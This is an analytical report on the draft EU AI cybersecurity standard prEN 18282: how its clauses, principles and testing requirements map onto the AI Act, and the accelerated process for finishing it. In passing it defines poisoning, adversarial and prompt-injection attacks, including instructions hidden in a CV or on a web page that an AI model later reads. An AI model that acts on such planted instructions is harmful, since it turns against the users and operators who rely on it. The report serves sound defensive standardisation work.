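Clause 9 covers how to decide which risks matter, a step that ENISA left to each project in 2021. The draft's methods feed into the provider's overall risk management for the AI system rather than a separate system, so that the security and safety teams do not keep two unrelated lists of risks.

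The definitions leave unclear whether the risks to consider are those to people or those to organizations. The introduction mentions harm to safety, health and fundamental rights, in line with the AI Act, but a note on the definition of cybersecurity risk, based on ISO/IEC 27000, refers to threats that cause "harm to an organization". The Joint Research Centre had already pointed out this difference between international standards and the Act.

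### Five kinds of attack and five verbs

Clause 10, on measures, makes up nearly half the length of the main clauses. The drafters built most of it from two lists in Article 15(5), one of attacks and one of the verbs "prevent", "detect", "respond", "resolve" and "control". Each attack class has a sub-clause with all five verbs as headings, for a total of 25 headings.

| Sub-clause | What the definitions cover | Five verbs? |
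|---|---|---|
| 10.1 Data poisoning | Manipulated training data, and data poisoned while the system is in use | Yes |
| 10.2 Model poisoning | Manipulated parameters, model designs, training processes or pre-trained components | Yes |
| 10.3 Adversarial attacks or model evasion | Attacks that alter correct behaviour on particular inputs | Yes |
| 10.4 Confidentiality attacks | Extracting or reconstructing training data, parameters or hidden instructions | Yes |
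| 10.5 Model flaws | Exploited weaknesses in a model's design, configuration or implementation | Yes |
| 10.6 Threats related to generative AI | Direct and indirect prompt injection, defined in Clause 3 | No |

This structure lets a provider or assessor check the standard against the law line by line. It also covers work after the sale. The draft defines "detect" as identifying an attack or an attempt, and "control" as limiting its consequences over time while the system keeps running. For the X-ray software, noticing a series of nearly identical images would be detection, and having a radiologist review every result until the cause is clear would be a form of control.

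Some of the draft's headings are harder to fill than others. An operator can resolve data poisoning by removing the poisoned samples and retraining the model. The draft also has a heading for resolving confidentiality attacks, but an operator cannot take back a model that a competitor has already copied.

Like Article 15(5), Clause 10 has no heading for attacks on availability. The definitions mention availability, and Clause 8 may cover sponge examples under threats, but sponge examples have no obvious place among the measures.

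The draft standard devotes only one sub-clause of about a page to generative AI, and that sub-clause does not use the five verbs. The other sub-clauses can also apply to language models, which face poisoning and theft too. Still, a page is very little, given that attacks on generative AI were a major subject of security research by 2026. A recruitment system that uses a language model to read CVs can be high-risk, and a hidden sentence in a CV may be the easiest way to attack it.

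### What the four principles allow

The draft's introduction sets out four principles for interpreting and applying it. Under Principle 1, the draft applies to high-risk systems, but providers of other systems can use it too. Principle 2 limits it to risks specific to AI, since other rules cover data governance, human oversight and conventional security. Under Principle 4, the aim is an appropriate level of resilience in line with the state of the art, because nobody can eliminate every risk.

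Principle 3 deals with immature technology, which ENISA had named as an obstacle to standards. It states that techniques are not equally mature or available for every type of system. If a technique is "not reasonably attainable", the provider can use other measures, as long as it can justify them in the technical documentation.

Without this flexibility, the committee would have had to wait for better defences or require methods that attackers already know how to defeat. In 2023, the Joint Research Centre had similarly allowed safeguards elsewhere in a system to make up for a weak model. The X-ray maker could argue that no training method makes its model resistant enough to adversarial examples, and document why restricting where its images come from is an adequate alternative.

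But the principle could also excuse weak security. A technique may be hard to attain because nobody has made it work, or merely because the provider finds it expensive. Most providers of Annex III systems also assess their own products. A company could decide that adversarial training was unattainable and accept its own written justification, which no outsider would examine unless a market surveillance authority asked for it.

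The Joint Research Centre accepted the possibility that some systems cannot comply at all, but Principle 3 does not mention it. The operator of an automated border gate, for example, may have no good alternative to justify. Clause 9 has a sub-clause on accepting risks, which may specify when a provider has to give up on a system.

The principles appear in the introduction, which cannot contain requirements under the usual rules for drafting standards. How much an assessor can rely on Principle 3, or on its demand for a justification, will therefore depend on whether the numbered clauses repeat it.

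### Conventional security stays outside

The draft standard excludes conventional security, which it defines as cybersecurity that is not specific to AI. DIN stated this exclusion even more plainly in an earlier project entry, which dates the start of the work to October 2024. The published draft adds that conventional requirements for the supporting infrastructure "remain applicable".

Bezombes and colleagues, writing for ENISA, proposed guidance that would extend general standards to AI. The draft standard prEN 18282 instead relies on those standards for what they already cover and adds new requirements for the rest. This avoids repeating ISO/IEC 27001 and lets the committee concentrate on attacks for which ENISA could offer only research papers.

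A provider could follow prEN 18282 in full without adopting any general security standard. The draft has no normative references, documents that users must apply to meet a standard's requirements. An annex on organisational controls covers AI management systems, good software engineering and adding AI to a company's information-security management, but only as recommendations.

The line between the two kinds of security is not always clear. If an intruder steals an administrator's password at the X-ray company and alters the model's parameters, the result is model poisoning as the draft defines it, but both the break-in and the best protection against it are ordinary. ENISA's 2021 table had the advantage of listing both access control and data cleaning as measures against the same threat.

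Article 15(5) covers any attempt to alter a high-risk system by exploiting its vulnerabilities, including ordinary ones. Following prEN 18282 may therefore give a presumption of conformity with only part of the requirement. The draft's Annex ZA sets out which parts of the Act the drafters aim to cover.

Standards under the Cyber Resilience Act could supply the rest for many products. The first appeared on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. The Act excludes the X-ray maker's product, so the maker would have to rely on its own sector's security rules.

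### ENISA's gaps compared with the draft

| Gap | Closest part of prEN 18282 |
|---|---|
| Common terminology | Clause 3, definitions |
| Classification of attacks | Clauses 3 and 10 |
| Test methods | Clause 11 |
| Metrics | 11.9, acceptance criteria |
| Traceability of data and components | No heading |
| Continuous learning | No heading; 11.2 covers life cycle triggers for testing |
| Competence of assessors | No heading |

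The drafters have made the most progress on terminology. They take security terms from ISO/IEC 27000, machine-learning terms from ISO/IEC 22989 and legal terms from EU law, so engineers and lawyers can use the same list. They also define "model flaw", which the AI Act does not. Their definition of "control" will cause confusion, because it covers only measures that limit an attack's consequences, whereas ISO/IEC 27002 and ENISA's 2021 report use the word for any security measure.

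They even tried to supply the link between "data poisoning" and "data manipulation" that Bezombes and colleagues had given as an example of a gap. In a note under the definition of data poisoning, they wrote that the attack can be called data manipulation in ISO/IEC 19761. But that standard is a method for measuring the size of software, and it doesn't explain how to prevent tampering. The passage quoted in the note uses "data manipulation" to mean any processing of data other than moving it.

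The draft standard's classification of attacks is broader than ENISA's. Confidentiality attacks include membership inference, model inversion and the extraction of a system's hidden instructions. Model theft includes both accessing the model directly and copying it through queries. The draft also defines an attack in which malicious code inside a model file runs when someone loads the file. It keeps ENISA's phrase "small perturbation" in its definition of an adversarial example, but has separate definitions for prompt injection.

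The classes still overlap. Data poisoning includes poisoning data that a system retrieves while in use, and indirect prompt injection includes instructions hidden in retrieved information. Both definitions seem to cover a sentence that an attacker plants on a web page and a company's assistant later reads. In practice, the classification determines whether a reader turns to the five headings on data poisoning or the single page on generative AI.

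Testing has its own clause, with headings for resistance to poisoning, adversarial attacks, confidentiality, exploitation of the model or algorithm, and red-team exercises, in which testers act as attackers. One sub-clause covers assumptions about what the attacker knows. This improves on ENISA's 2021 report, but the clause is only about three pages long, so it is unlikely to contain detailed procedures for images, malware, speech and language. Testers will probably need other documents for those.

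Metrics are the hardest gap to judge from the outside. The drafters promise in the scope to provide objective criteria for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal. The sub-clause on acceptance criteria is less than a page long, and it could either set thresholds or require providers to choose and explain their own. If providers choose their own, two companies could get the same test result for the same model and disagree about whether it passes.

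No heading in the draft mentions traceability, provenance or lineage, although the requirements on preventing poisoning may cover them. Annex D, a binding part of the draft, concerns AI-specific assets, which a provider must identify before it can trace them. Principle 2 leaves data governance to other requirements. If the standards on data quality treat provenance mainly as a matter of quality, it might be that no standard requires records detailed enough to find a poisoned sample.

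The draft also has no heading for continuous learning. Polemi and Praça argued in June 2023 that an evaluation against fixed requirements quickly goes out of date and that risk assessment must continue while a system learns. The draft's sub-clause on when to test during the life cycle is the obvious place to address this. If each retraining counted as a reason to test again, a spam filter that retrains itself every night would need testing every day.

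The contents list has no clause on the skills of people who test or assess a system, so this gap remains, though a standard for providers may not be the right place to fill it.

### A delayed enquiry and a shortened process

In a public enquiry, national standards bodies collect comments and vote on a draft. According to iTeh Standards, the enquiry on prEN 18282 was due by 27 August 2025 but opened on 7 May 2026, more than eight months late.

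By October 2025, CEN and CENELEC had decided to speed up the work. Their technical boards wanted the main AI Act standards to be available by the last quarter of 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, they assigned a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive the texts for information and final comments. The announcement does not name the six drafts, but prEN 18282 was already overdue and may have been one of them.

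Normally the committee revises the text after the enquiry, and a formal vote follows. The boards also decided that, if the enquiry result is positive, CEN and CENELEC can skip that vote and leave the comments for the next version, which JTC 21 will start preparing immediately after publication.

CEN and CENELEC call these measures exceptional and temporary, and say the enquiry remains open to all national members and stakeholders. But a mistake that national bodies point out, such as the misleading reference to data manipulation, could still appear in the published standard. A provider might then have to work to a text that the committee already planned to change. Waiting longer, however, would leave providers without any standard in the meantime.

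Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, which concerns another AI Act standard, that countries have twelve weeks to vote and comment in such an enquiry. For prEN 18282, that period would have ended on 30 July 2026. Germany accepted public comments only until 15 July, and Lithuania only until 14 July. CEN and CENELEC do not appear to have announced the result by December 2026, so it is not yet clear whether they will skip the formal vote, which Lithuania still lists as a later stage.

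iTeh Standards forecasts publication on 12 January 2027, shortly after the target that the boards had set. Such dates are only rough. iTeh Standards also forecast January 2027 for EN 18286, a standard on quality management, but that one was ready months earlier. On 19 October 2026 the Commission announced that it had cited EN 18286 in the *Official Journal*, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, which describes it as the first harmonised standard for quality management of high-risk AI systems.

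After the cybersecurity standard is published, the Commission must still cite it. For EN 18286, almost a year passed between the start of the enquiry and the announcement of the citation. At the same pace, the Commission would cite the cybersecurity standard in late April 2027. Providers of Annex III systems would then have about seven months to apply it before the requirements take effect on 2 December 2027.
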